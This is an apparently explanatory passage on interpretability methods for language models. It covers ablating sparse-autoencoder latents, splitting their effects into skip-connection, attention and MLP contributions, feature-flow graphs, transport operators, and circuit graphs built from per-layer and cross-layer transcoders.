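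Zero is a less extreme value for most SAE latents than for an attention head, because the latents are usually inactive. If a latent fires on 0.4 percent of tokens with an average strength of 5, its mean over all tokens is 0.02 and a resampled value is almost always 0, so replacing the latent's value with zero, the mean or a resampled value gives nearly the same number. The three can differ much more if the latent fires on most tokens, or if the experimenter takes the mean only over tokens where it is active.

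### What a small effect leaves open

A small total effect shows that the output changes little when the latent takes the chosen replacement value on the chosen texts. This answers the question of someone who only wants to know whether removing the latent would change the model's behavior. It doesn't show that the latent has no role in the normal run, because there are several other explanations:

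| Possible explanation | Further test |
|---|---|
| another component can do the same job | ablate the two together |
| two routes from the latent cancel each other | hold a mediator on one route at its normal value |
| the replacement value leaves most of the signal in place | try several values, including one from a contrasting text |
| effects in different contexts cancel in the average | report effects for separate contexts |

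Testing components one at a time can't rule out the first explanation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the primary component is gone. In an IOI experiment on GPT-2 small, the preference for the right name started at 2.57, and ablating the three main name-copying heads lowered it by only 0.28. Ablating these heads together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

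Their method measures each candidate's effect before and after removing the primary heads, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. The probability that a known backup ranked above another head was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the probability fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing. The experimenter has to know the primary components in advance. Whether the method works as well for latents remains to be tested.

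A small relay share is also inconclusive, even if the estimates from restoring and removing agree. Suppose that latent *i* acts through three downstream latents, each with activation 1 normally and 0 after the ablation, and that the output is their median. Restoring one downstream latent in the ablated run leaves the output at 0, and removing one from the normal run leaves it at 1. Each downstream latent therefore has a relay share of 0 percent by both estimates, although restoring or removing any two together gives 100 percent.

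## Carried by the skip connection or written by attention or an MLP

A relay effect measures how much a downstream latent changes after an ablation, but not how the change got there. The skip connection may have carried it unchanged, or the attention and MLP blocks may have written something different in response to the ablation. An experimenter can separate these contributions exactly within a single layer.

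### The exact split for one layer

Let latent *i* belong to the residual-stream dictionary after layer ℓ − 1, and latent *j* to the one after layer ℓ. Ablating latent *i* adds $\delta = -z_i d_i$ to the stream. Let $\Delta_{\text{att}}$ be the resulting change in the attention block's output and $\Delta_{\text{MLP}}$ the change in the MLP's output. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the stream after layer ℓ changes by

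$$\tilde x^{\ell} - x^{\ell} = \delta + \Delta_{\text{att}} + \Delta_{\text{MLP}} .$$

A pre-activation is a dot product plus a fixed offset, and the offset cancels when we subtract. The pre-activation of latent *j* therefore changes by

$$\Delta a_j = e_j \cdot \delta \;+\; e_j \cdot \Delta_{\text{att}} \;+\; e_j \cdot \Delta_{\text{MLP}} .$$

The skip term, $e_j \cdot \delta = -z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$, is the earlier estimate from weights. The attention and MLP terms require a normal run and an ablated run of the layer, with both blocks' outputs stored each time.

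Suppose latent *i* has activation 2 and $e_j \cdot d_i$ is 0.7, so the skip term is −1.4. The table shows what each source contributes to latent *j* in the two runs.

| | Stream from layer ℓ − 1 | Attention | MLP | Offset | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before ablation | 1.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| after ablation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| change | −1.4 | −0.2 | +0.9 | 0 | −0.7 |

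The relay effect on the pre-activation was −0.7, but the skip connection alone carried a loss twice that size. Attention added slightly to the loss, and the MLP offset more than half of it, which is self-repair in a single latent. Percentages are confusing here because the skip term is 200 percent of the total and the MLP term is −129 percent.

The first two rows help explain the changes. An MLP term of +0.9 could mean that the MLP stopped making a negative contribution to latent *j*, started making a positive one, or both. Here it did both, since its contribution went from −0.6 to 0.3.

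### Conditions for the split

The downstream dictionary has to encode the residual stream. If latent *j* belongs to a dictionary for MLP outputs, its pre-activation changes only by $e_j \cdot \Delta_{\text{MLP}}$, and the skip connection can affect it only through the MLP's input.

The stored outputs must also be the vectors that the blocks add to the stream. In Gemma 2, that means storing them after the normalization at the end of each block. Some models, including the Pythia family, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input. The split still holds for them, but attention's output can't affect the MLP in the same layer.

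Finally, the dictionary must not rescale each input separately, for example by dividing it by its own length. Subtracting a fixed vector or multiplying all inputs by one constant causes no problem. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a dot product of 2.0 with $e_j$, so the reading of latent *j* is 0.20 after dividing by length. If an ablation shortens the stream to 9 without changing the dot product, the reading rises to 0.22, even though the three terms add up to zero.

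Thresholds break the split for activations, even when it is exact for pre-activations. If latent *j* is a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1.5, its activation falls from 2.0 to 0. How much of that fall belongs to each source depends on the order in which we add the terms:

| Order | Skip | Attention | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skip, attention, MLP | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| MLP, attention, skip | −2.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 | −2.0 |

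Neither order is more correct, so it is better to split the pre-activation and state separately whether the latent crossed its threshold. With TopK, latent *j* can also switch off because the pre-activation of another latent *g* now exceeds its own. The gap between their pre-activations splits the same way, with $e_j - e_g$ in place of $e_j$.

### Freezing attention to separate what the MLP reads

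The MLP receives the stream after attention has added its output, so it responds to attention's change as well as to the ablation itself. To separate the two, an experimenter can hold attention at its normal output and run the MLP again:

$$\Delta_{\text{MLP}}^{\text{frozen}} = \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}} + \delta) - \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}) .$$

This is a small case of path patching. Suppose the MLP term is +0.6 with attention frozen and +0.9 in the full ablation. The additional +0.3 arises only when attention also changes. Attention therefore lowers latent *j* by 0.2 through its own output but raises it by 0.3 through the MLP, for a total effect of +0.1. This matches the change in the latent's pre-activation, which falls by 0.8 with attention frozen and by 0.7 in the full ablation. Attention's own term therefore has the opposite sign to its total effect.

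Part of the +0.3 may come from an interaction between δ and attention's change. If the MLP received attention's change without δ, its term might be only +0.1. The remaining 0.2 would then be the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present.

### Several layers

Across several layers, the split has one skip term and two terms for every layer in between:

$$\Delta a_j = e_j \cdot \delta + \sum_{m} \left( e_j \cdot \Delta_{\text{att}}^{m} + e_j \cdot \Delta_{\text{MLP}}^{m} \right) .$$

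In the earlier "court" example, an MLP in layer 12 cancels the direction that latent *i* detects at layer 8, and an MLP in layer 15 writes it again from the original token signal. Ablating latent *i* gives a skip term of −1 for latent *j* at layer 20. The layer 12 MLP then has nothing to cancel, so its term is +1, and the layer 15 MLP's term is 0. The relay effect is therefore 0, the same as if latent *i* had no connection to latent *j*. Splitting the effect into these terms shows that there was a direct contribution and that layer 12 removed it.

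A large skip term is therefore not enough to show that a feature persists. It measures how much latent *j* would change if the outputs of all the blocks in between stayed fixed, and in this example one block's output changes.

### Feature-flow graphs

Splitting every pair of latents would take a very large number of runs. Flow graphs, which Laptev and colleagues build from decoder cosines, need only the weights of the dictionaries. To find where a latent in the stream after layer ℓ came from, they compare its decoder direction with every latent at three other sites: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. At each site they keep the highest cosine. Writing $s_R$, $s_A$ and $s_M$ for these three values, they sort latents into four classes:

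| $s_R$ | $s_A$ or $s_M$ | Class | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | both low | translated | already in the stream |
| high | at least one high | processed | in the stream, then changed by a block |
| low | at least one high | newborn | created by attention or the MLP |
| low | both low | unexplained | no single match |

The cutoffs for high and low differ from layer to layer. Repeating the comparison backward through the model produces a graph of a latent's possible ancestors. For Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention dictionaries, because the Gemma Scope ones are trained on attention outputs before the matrix that maps them into the residual stream.

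One graph starts from latent 14,548 at layer 24, which represents particle physics. At layer 7 it passes through latent 16,335, which has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and measurements but only 0.30 with its best match in the stream, a latent for dark matter. At layer 17 it passes through latent 8,130, which has cosines of 0.79 with an MLP latent and 0.48 with a stream latent. Laptev and colleagues call both latents "processed" and suggest that the MLPs added new meaning to an existing theme. By the table, though, the layer 7 latent would be "newborn" unless 0.30 counts as high at that layer, so whether a feature is classed as changed or new depends heavily on the cutoff.

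To compare the classes with activations on real text, Laptev and colleagues checked which of a latent's three matches were active on the same token. They used 250 texts from each of four datasets, with five tokens per text. If only the match in the previous stream was active, they labeled the latent as coming from the stream. If none was active, they labeled it "From nowhere", and this group was the largest. The share of latents coming only from the stream began to rise around layer 16, and the share coming only from the MLP fell after layer 18, which suggests that the late layers create fewer new features. Attention was rarely a source in Gemma 2 but was common in a Llama model with dictionaries from another team. Laptev and colleagues suspect that their own attention dictionaries were undertrained.

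The cosines agreed with the activity groups. For example, attention cosines differed significantly between latents whose MLP match alone was active and latents whose MLP and attention matches were both active, at every layer and in every dataset. But the same latent could belong to different groups on different tokens, so a label such as "newborn" describes a latent's typical history at best and may not apply every time it fires.

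### Deactivation tests

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether removing a match switches off the later latent. They took 35 texts with five tokens each, and up to 25 active latents per token at layers 6, 12 and 18, for 13,106 latent activations in total. They subtracted the match's contribution from the previous stream, the attention output or the MLP output, at that token only. Their measure of the effect is

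$$1 - \frac{z_j^{\text{new}}}{z_j^{\text{old}}} ,$$

which is 1 if the target switches off completely and 0.75 if it falls from 2.0 to 0.5.

Laptev and colleagues switched off the target far more often by removing the match with the highest cosine similarity than by removing one picked at random from the five highest. Removing one match had less effect when the target had several active matches than when it had only one. They usually had to remove all the active matches to switch off the target. Even with no active match, the target was often as likely to stay active as to switch off, so the graph was missing some of the target's causes. Laptev and colleagues list attention between tokens as one cause their method can't detect.

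These results support the graphs, though less strongly than they seem to. The MLP's output is the last thing a layer adds to the stream, so no other block in that layer can respond to an edit of it. Subtracting the contribution of an MLP latent *k* changes the target's pre-activation by exactly $-z_k\,(e_j \cdot d_k)$, which one could calculate without the experiment. If the decoder cosine is high and the target's encoder points roughly the same way as its decoder, a large drop is almost certain. The test on the previous stream is more informative because attention and the MLP can both respond. None of the tests removed an unrelated latent of similar size, so they don't show how often a general disturbance would switch off a target.

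When Laptev and colleagues gradually weakened a match, the target's activation fell nonlinearly. They attribute this to other pathways that still carried the information, but a JumpReLU threshold would also produce a nonlinear fall, since the target declines steadily and then drops to zero. After they removed an MLP match, the target sometimes gained an active match in the attention output of the same layer, even though attention runs before the MLP. They call this unexpected and treat it as sporadic. Numerical noise near a threshold or an error in the code seems more likely than a real response to the removal.

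### Why cosine alone does not prove origin

A cosine compares directions but doesn't account for how strongly each latent fires. Suppose the best match in the previous stream has a cosine of 0.5 with the target and an activation of 10, while the best match in the MLP output has a cosine of 0.8 and an activation of 1. If the target's encoder and decoder directions are the same, these matches contribute 5.0 and 0.8 to its pre-activation. So 86 percent of their combined contribution was already in the stream, although a reader comparing only the cosines might conclude that the MLP created the feature.

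A feature can also reach the target in pieces. If the target's direction is an equal mixture of *n* orthogonal directions, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two directions and 0.50 for four. The stream could carry all the pieces forward unchanged, and the target would still look new or unexplained because no single latent resembles it. A low cosine may also come from the dictionaries, since even two dictionaries for the same layer often differ in their individual latents.

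A high cosine with the previous stream can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the stream contributes 3 to the target, attention cancels it with −3, and the MLP writes 3 again. The feature looks carried over, but the MLP wrote all of what remains after the layer. If the MLP's dictionary spreads that contribution over several latents, $s_M$ may be low too, in which case the latent is classified as translated.

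The contributions in the before-and-after table avoid these errors because they include the strength of what each block writes on a given token. Computing them takes only one normal run of the model. A practical approach is to use cosines to propose an origin, check it against these contributions, and then ablate it to test whether the target depends on it.

### Activation transport operators

Another way to look for features that the stream carries forward is to predict the later stream from the earlier one. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fit a linear map with an offset from the stream at layer A to the stream *k* layers later:

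$$\hat x^{A+k} = T x^{A} + b .$$

They fit *T* and *b* on activations from ordinary text. A penalty on large weights (regularization) keeps the map from fitting noise, and they can also limit the map's rank, the number of independent directions it passes on. This resembles the prediction step in ReSAE, but here the aim is to score individual latents. For each latent *f* in the later dictionary, they compare the projection of the true stream onto its decoder direction, $p = d_f \cdot x^{A+k}$, with the projection of the predicted stream, $\hat p = d_f \cdot \hat x^{A+k}$:

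$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (p - \hat p)^2}{\sum (p - \bar p)^2} .$$

If the true projections have a variance of 4 and the mean squared error is 0.2, $R^2$ is 0.95. Szablewski and Masiak take a high $R^2$ as a sign that the feature traveled linearly, and a low $R^2$ as a sign that a later block built it.

With layer 10 as the target, many latents scored above 0.95 when the source was one or four layers earlier. Scores fell as the distance grew, and they were lower for targets late in the model, even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that the early layers have room for new features, while later ones delete old information to make space. This explanation is tentative because they tested a different set of latents at each target layer. Contrary to the general pattern, $R^2$ for targets at layer 21 was lowest at a distance of ten layers and rose again at greater distances, a result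 they leave for later work.

They also estimate how many directions take part in linear transport. Canonical correlation analysis finds pairs of directions, one at each layer, whose values correlate as strongly as possible. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of pair *i*, the effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4} .$$

For target layer 10, the effective dimension was 2,198 over one layer, 1,453 over seven and 1,291 over ten. The decline suggests that predictable content becomes concentrated in fewer directions as distance grows. But the measure depends only on how evenly predictability is spread, not on how high it is. Four pairs have an effective dimension of 4 whether they all have $\rho^2 = 1$ or all have $\rho^2 = 0.1$. The figure of 2,198 therefore doesn't mean that the stream preserves that many directions from one layer to the next.

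Szablewski and Masiak also replaced the true stream with the predicted one at five of 256 token positions and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. For distances below five layers, the increase was under 1.2 percent of the increase from setting the stream to zero at those positions. At ten layers, it was 7.1 percent. As Gao and colleagues noted for SAEs, even a poor substitute looks good compared with zeroing.

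### What a high or low transport score leaves open

Szablewski and Masiak note that they studied only one model, haven't yet used the maps to edit individual features, and predicted each token's stream only from the same token. Their maps also can't distinguish a feature that the stream carried forward from one that a later block built as a linear combination of earlier features. They conclude that they underestimate how many features later blocks create.

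The last limit matters most for telling whether the skip connection carried a latent or a sublayer wrote it. Like the matrix *G* in ReSAE, *T* can learn to predict "Paris" from "Eiffel Tower", so "Paris" can have an $R^2$ of 1 even though an MLP wrote it. A simple check would be to replace *T* with the identity, so that the prediction for latent *f* is $d_f \cdot x^{A}$ plus an offset. A latent that scores well with the fitted map but badly with the identity probably depends partly on the blocks in between. Even a high score with the identity wouldn't prove that the skip connection carried the latent, because one block could cancel a direction and a later one could restore it.

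The projection onto $d_f$ also differs from the activation of latent *f*, because it includes everything in the stream that overlaps with that direction, even on tokens where *f* is inactive. A map could therefore score well by predicting this other content while missing the few tokens where *f* is active. Scoring the map only on those tokens, and using the encoder direction instead of the decoder direction, would be closer to measuring relay.

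A low score is also inconclusive. If attention copies a feature unchanged from an earlier token, the transport is linear, but the residual stream at the target token doesn't contain the feature before the copy. A same-token map therefore has nothing to predict the feature from, and a later block appears to have built it.

### Same-token and cross-token relay

The exact split makes it possible to separate relay within a token from relay between tokens. Suppose that an experimenter ablates latent *i* at position *t* only. At a later position *s*, the incoming stream hasn't changed, so the skip term of the next layer is zero there:

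$$\Delta a_j(s) = e_j \cdot \Delta_{\text{att}}(s) + e_j \cdot \Delta_{\text{MLP}}(s) .$$

The MLP processes each position separately, so its output at *s* can change only if attention's output at *s* changes first. Within one layer, every effect on another token therefore begins with attention, even if the MLP term is larger.

The skip connection can carry the change along position *t* for a few layers before attention copies it to position *s*, and the skip connection at *s* can then carry it further. To find where the copying happened, an experimenter has to record the attention terms at *s* layer by layer. This works only if the ablation is limited to one position. Ablating latent *i* on every token where it fires also changes the incoming stream at *s* if latent *i* is active there, and the skip term then mixes with what attention copies from other positions.

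### A case in which the skip connection carries part of the signal

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, measured both routes in 45 transformers, each with two layers, one attention head per layer and 4,051 parameters. The models read groups of three tokens in random order. In each group, one token is the parent and the other two are its children. The parent has one of two values, and each child tends to take the same value as the parent. A model that has read one child can therefore estimate the parent's value, and a second child with the same value makes the estimate more certain.

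They patched the attention output at the last token with its value from a run with a different last token. They then measured the fraction of the difference in the model's output that the patch recovered. In every model, nearly all of attention's effect came from one layer. Patching both attention layers recovered no more than patching that layer alone, and less than the whole difference. Patching the skip connection alone recovered 0.469 of the difference.

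This makes sense because the two runs differ in the last token, whose embedding reaches the later blocks along the skip connection. An experimenter who patched only attention would miss almost half of the signal and might look for it in the wrong place. Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that attention and the skip connection together account for the whole difference, as we should expect, since the stream after an attention block is the sum of what the skip connection carries and what attention adds. But the separate recoveries need not sum to 1, because the later blocks and the final normalization are nonlinear.

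Their other measurements fit the rule about positions. Before the working attention layer, the stream at the second token contained almost nothing about the first. After that layer, the stream was close to an average of what each token would produce alone, with weights between 0.54 and 0.57. The skip connection therefore carried the information about the current token, and attention added the information about the earlier one.

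The split must account for rescaling, as the same models show. Before the final normalization, the stream is exactly the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of two attention blocks and two MLPs. Each part adds separately to the model's preference for one parent value over the other, but the normalization divides them all by a number that depends on the whole vector. When a second child agreed with the first, the preference grew mainly because this divisor shrank, which a split that left out the divisor would miss.

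These models have only 16 dimensions, and Mohammadpour and Franke patched whole outputs instead of latents. The figure of 0.469 is specific to their task. More generally, low recovery from an attention patch can mean that the skip connection carried the rest, and patching the skip connection tests this directly.

### Tracing a latent back to attention heads

When the attention term is large, the next step is to find which heads produced it. An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the term splits exactly:

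$$e_j \cdot \Delta_{\text{att}} = \sum_h e_j \cdot \Delta_h ,$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the change in what head *h* adds to the stream. In Gemma 2, the normalization at the end of the block rescales this sum, so the heads' contributions add up exactly only before that step.

A head's contribution can change because it attends to a token more or less, or because the content it copies from that token has changed. Suppose a head gives a landmark token an attention weight of 0.5, and the copied content has a dot product of 2.0 with $e_j$, for a contribution of 1.0. After an ablation, the weight is 0.4 and the dot product is 1.0, so the contribution falls by 0.6 to 0.4. The change in content alone would lower it by 0.5, and the change in attention alone by 0.2. These add up to 0.1 more than the actual drop because the contribution is the product of the weight and the dot product.

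This split covers only the heads' direct contributions within a layer. Heads in earlier layers can also affect latent *j* through the blocks that follow them, and gradients can be used to estimate those effects with little compute. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) did this with attribution patching in LLaVA-MORE, a model that answers questions about images and has Llama 3.1 8B as its language component. They started with latents that respond to spatial relations such as "above" or "left of". For each one, they projected the stream onto the latent's decoder direction and took the gradient of that projection with respect to the queries and keys of earlier heads.

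They then compared a normal run with a corrupted one in which an average embedding replaced every image token, which removes the spatial detail. If *q* stands for a head's queries or keys and ∇ for the gradient, their two scores are

$$(q_{\text{corr}} - q_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{\text{clean}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (q_{\text{clean}} - q_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla_{\text{corr}} .$$

One score estimates the effect of removing the spatial detail, and the other estimates the effect of restoring it. They would have the same size if the latent responded linearly, so comparing them partially checks the linear approximation. For example, if the response is $q^2$, with *q* = 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the true change has size 4, but the scores are −8 for removal and 0 for restoration.

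The attribution scores usually peaked in the middle layers, where a few heads stood out. The two methods often agreed on the top heads. One head in layer 13 recurred across several questions about whether one object was on top of another, and it attended to the relevant parts of the image. The lowest-ranked heads did not show this pattern on the same images.

The latents affect the model's answers. Removing the direction of a latent for "above" at layer 7 lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on matching spatial questions and by 0.1 on general questions. Removing random latents from the same layer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. But this experiment doesn't test whether attention heads affect the latents. The evidence for that is a gradient estimate, and Naghashyar and colleagues say that more ablation and steering studies are needed to establish causation.

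Scoring heads by their queries and keys also limits what the scores can detect. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, while separate vectors, called values, determine what it copies. If a head attends to the same image patch in both runs but copies different content from it, its queries and keys may hardly change, so it may score low even if it supplies most of what the latent detects. Repeating the calculation with values would cover this case. The most direct test would be to patch the top heads one at a time and measure the latent's pre-activation.

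## What circuit graphs show and omit about attention and MLPs

A circuit graph joins many latents into one diagram of how a model reached an output. Each node is usually a latent at one token position, and each edge estimates the effect of one node on another. The meaning of an edge depends on the kind of dictionary and on what the researchers hold fixed.

### Gradient edges between sparse autoencoders

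In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They left the model intact and rewrote each of these vectors as its active latents plus the reconstruction error, which has its own node in the graph.

To choose the nodes, they compare prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measure the model's preference *m* for "are" over "is". A node's effect is the change in *m* when the node takes its value from the other prompt. They estimate it by averaging gradients over ten steps between the two values, because a single gradient underestimated some effects in early layers. The edge from a node *u* to a later node *v* is

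$$\text{edge}(u \to v) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,(u' - u),$$

where *u*′ is the value of *u* in the other prompt. Suppose that *u* rises by 3, each unit of *u* adds 0.4 to *v*, and each unit of *v* adds 0.5 to *m*. The edge is then 0.6. It estimates the indirect effect of *u* on the output through *v*, not the relay effect of *u* on *v*.

For two latents in the streams before and after a layer, Marks and colleagues subtract the routes through that layer's attention and MLP nodes, *k*:

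$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial u} - \sum_k \frac{\partial v}{\partial k}\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial u} .$$

This leaves the skip connection's part, because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel. In a model that runs attention first, some of the effect passes through attention and then the MLP, and the formula would subtract that part twice unless one of the derivatives stops at the attention node.

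These graphs therefore separate attention, the MLP and the skip connection. But an attention latent describes what the whole attention block added, not which head added it. An edge into that latent also combines two effects, since the upstream latent can change both what a head copies and where it attends.

Marks and colleagues test a circuit *C* by setting every node outside it to its average value. Its faithfulness is

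$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. On average, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the circuits they interpret are smaller and much less faithful. Their circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the boundaries of the clause and help move this information to the verb's position. The account is plausible, but the circuit recovers only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb.

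### Transcoders for single layers

In an SAE graph, an edge through an MLP summarizes the responses of thousands of neurons, and its strength varies with the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons with sparse latents that predict the MLP's output from its input:

$$\text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}^{m}) \approx c^{m} + \sum_i z_i^{m} d_i^{m}, \qquad z_i^{m} = \sigma(e_i^{m} \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{m} + b_i^{m}) .$$

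If we ignore normalization, latent *i* contributes $z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$ directly to a later latent *j* at the same token. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, which is why *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposes using transcoders to study MLP circuits independently of any one input. The product is the same as the earlier estimate from weights, which failed when sublayers in between responded. Here the MLPs in between have their own latents, so the graph can show their responses as separate paths.

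The evidence on whether transcoders are better than SAEs is mixed. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders preserve more of a model's behavior and have more interpretable latents, but can show just as much feature absorption. It contains no circuit experiments. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the Gemma Scope transcoders did worse than SAEs on MLP outputs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Some disadvantage is expected because an SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to compute that vector from the MLP's input.

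### One latent for several MLPs

Transformers often strengthen a feature over several layers, and per-layer transcoders then need a new latent for it each time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this with cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. Leaving out offsets, the predicted MLP output at layer *m* is

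$$\hat y^{\,m} = \sum_{\ell \le m} \sum_i z_i^{\ell}\, d_i^{\,\ell \to m} .$$

Suppose the MLPs at layers 4, 5 and 6 all add the same "Copenhagen" direction. A single cross-layer latent that reads from layer 4 can account for all three, with one decoder direction for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues saw this kind of merging on a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country. The per-layer graph had a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph reduced to latents at layer 1. For a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer places where a missing latent can break the chain.

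The cost is that a node no longer corresponds to one MLP. For two latents at the same token, a source *s* and a target *t*, the edge along the skip connection adds up everything *s* writes before the target's layer:

$$z_s \; e_t \cdot \sum_{m=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\,\ell_s \to m} .$$

The edge weight is $z_s$ times the sum of the layers' dot products, so it doesn't show how much each layer contributes. If $z_s$ is 2, dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three layers give an edge weight of 2, and so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A researcher can recover the separate terms from the decoder, as *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) does for an image model.

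Even the separate terms show only which MLP outputs the latent helps to predict, not which inputs each MLP responded to. The layer 6 MLP might respond to the original Copenhagen signal, to what layer 5 added, or to a Denmark feature that appeared in between. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph can't show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

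### When merging removes a real step

The training loss favors merging latents across layers, whether or not the later MLPs repeat the same feature. The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a latent's decoder vectors. Three decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ in one latent, but a total length of 3 in three separate latents. The penalty also levels off for strongly active latents, so extra vectors add even less to it. This means a latent can write the result of a later computation with little added penalty, so the transcoder doesn't need the latents in between.

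*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network with hand-set weights that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways the two XORs can be true, and one neuron in the second layer adds their outputs and fires if the total exceeds 1.

In the LessWrong post of the same title, a cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers of this network perfectly without activating any second-layer latent. Eight first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly from the inputs. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but they had to keep the second step of the computation.

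The difference matters when we intervene on the network. Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, so that two first-layer neurons output 1 and the final output is 1. Deleting one of those neurons' outputs from the stream lowers the real network's final output to 0, because the second layer no longer receives a total above 1. The lookup table would still give 1, because it uses only the original inputs.

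The evidence from language models is less direct, and the post itself calls it indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of these models. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, the number of active latents per token was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later ones, while in per-layer transcoders it was similar across layers. In circuit graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from latents in the first two layers, while contributions in the per-layer graphs were spread across the model's layers. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different teams, so differences in training could account for part of this contrast. Some of the concentration in early layers could also be correct, since a feature that appears early and persists belongs in an early layer.

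How well a transcoder reproduces the model's output also doesn't show whether it describes the model's computation correctly. In the image model, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders substituted for the MLPs about equally well, even though they describe the computation differently.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Some transcoder latents correspond to individual MLP neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions align closely with those of the same neuron. Their usual cutoff is a cosine of 0.6 or 0.7. Across 13 open-source transcoders, neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but made up roughly half of the activations in late layers. In the transcoder for Gemma 3 27B, they were 37 percent of late-layer latents and 83 percent of activations.

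Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. These responses can differ even when the outputs agree, just as two curves can cross at a point with different slopes. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. Graph edges are meant to predict the effects of changes, so this is a serious problem for edges through the other latents. Agreement might be better for larger interventions, but they didn't test this.

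Neuron features were also more reproducible. In dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, roughly 13,000 had a close match in a second training run, and about 9,600 of these were neuron features.

For cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much each latent writes to layers after its own. With layer ℓ as the one the latent reads from, the cross-layer decoder ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_{m > \ell} \lVert d^{\,\ell \to m} \rVert^2}{\sum_{m \ge \ell} \lVert d^{\,\ell \to m} \rVert^2} .$$

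In transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents that didn't resemble any neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of neuron-like latents had ratios around 0.5. At every layer, latents more similar to a neuron tended to have lower ratios, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski tentatively suggest that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's real computation.

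The ratio is weak evidence for this by itself. A neuron writes only to its own MLP's output, so a latent that copies a neuron should write less to later layers even if all the other latents are accurate. The ratio also depends on the number of remaining layers. A latent in the first of 26 layers whose decoder directions all have the same length would have a ratio of 25/26, or 0.96.

Their experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B also suggests a role for latents that aren't neuron features. They identified 87 transcoder latents at layer 18 that write to a small subspace the model uses for addition, and 63 of these closely resembled neurons in what they write. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2 percent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 artifacts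 of incomplete training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by about 45 points more than removing the 63 alone, so they seem to matter when the neuron-like latents are missing, as backups would.

### What error nodes leave unexplained

Marks and colleagues' SAEs left 1 to 15 percent of the variance as reconstruction error. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged performance on subject-verb agreement, while removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The latents alone therefore don't contain everything the model needs. The error nodes weren't sufficient either, since removing a few important latents eliminated the model's performance even with every error node in place.

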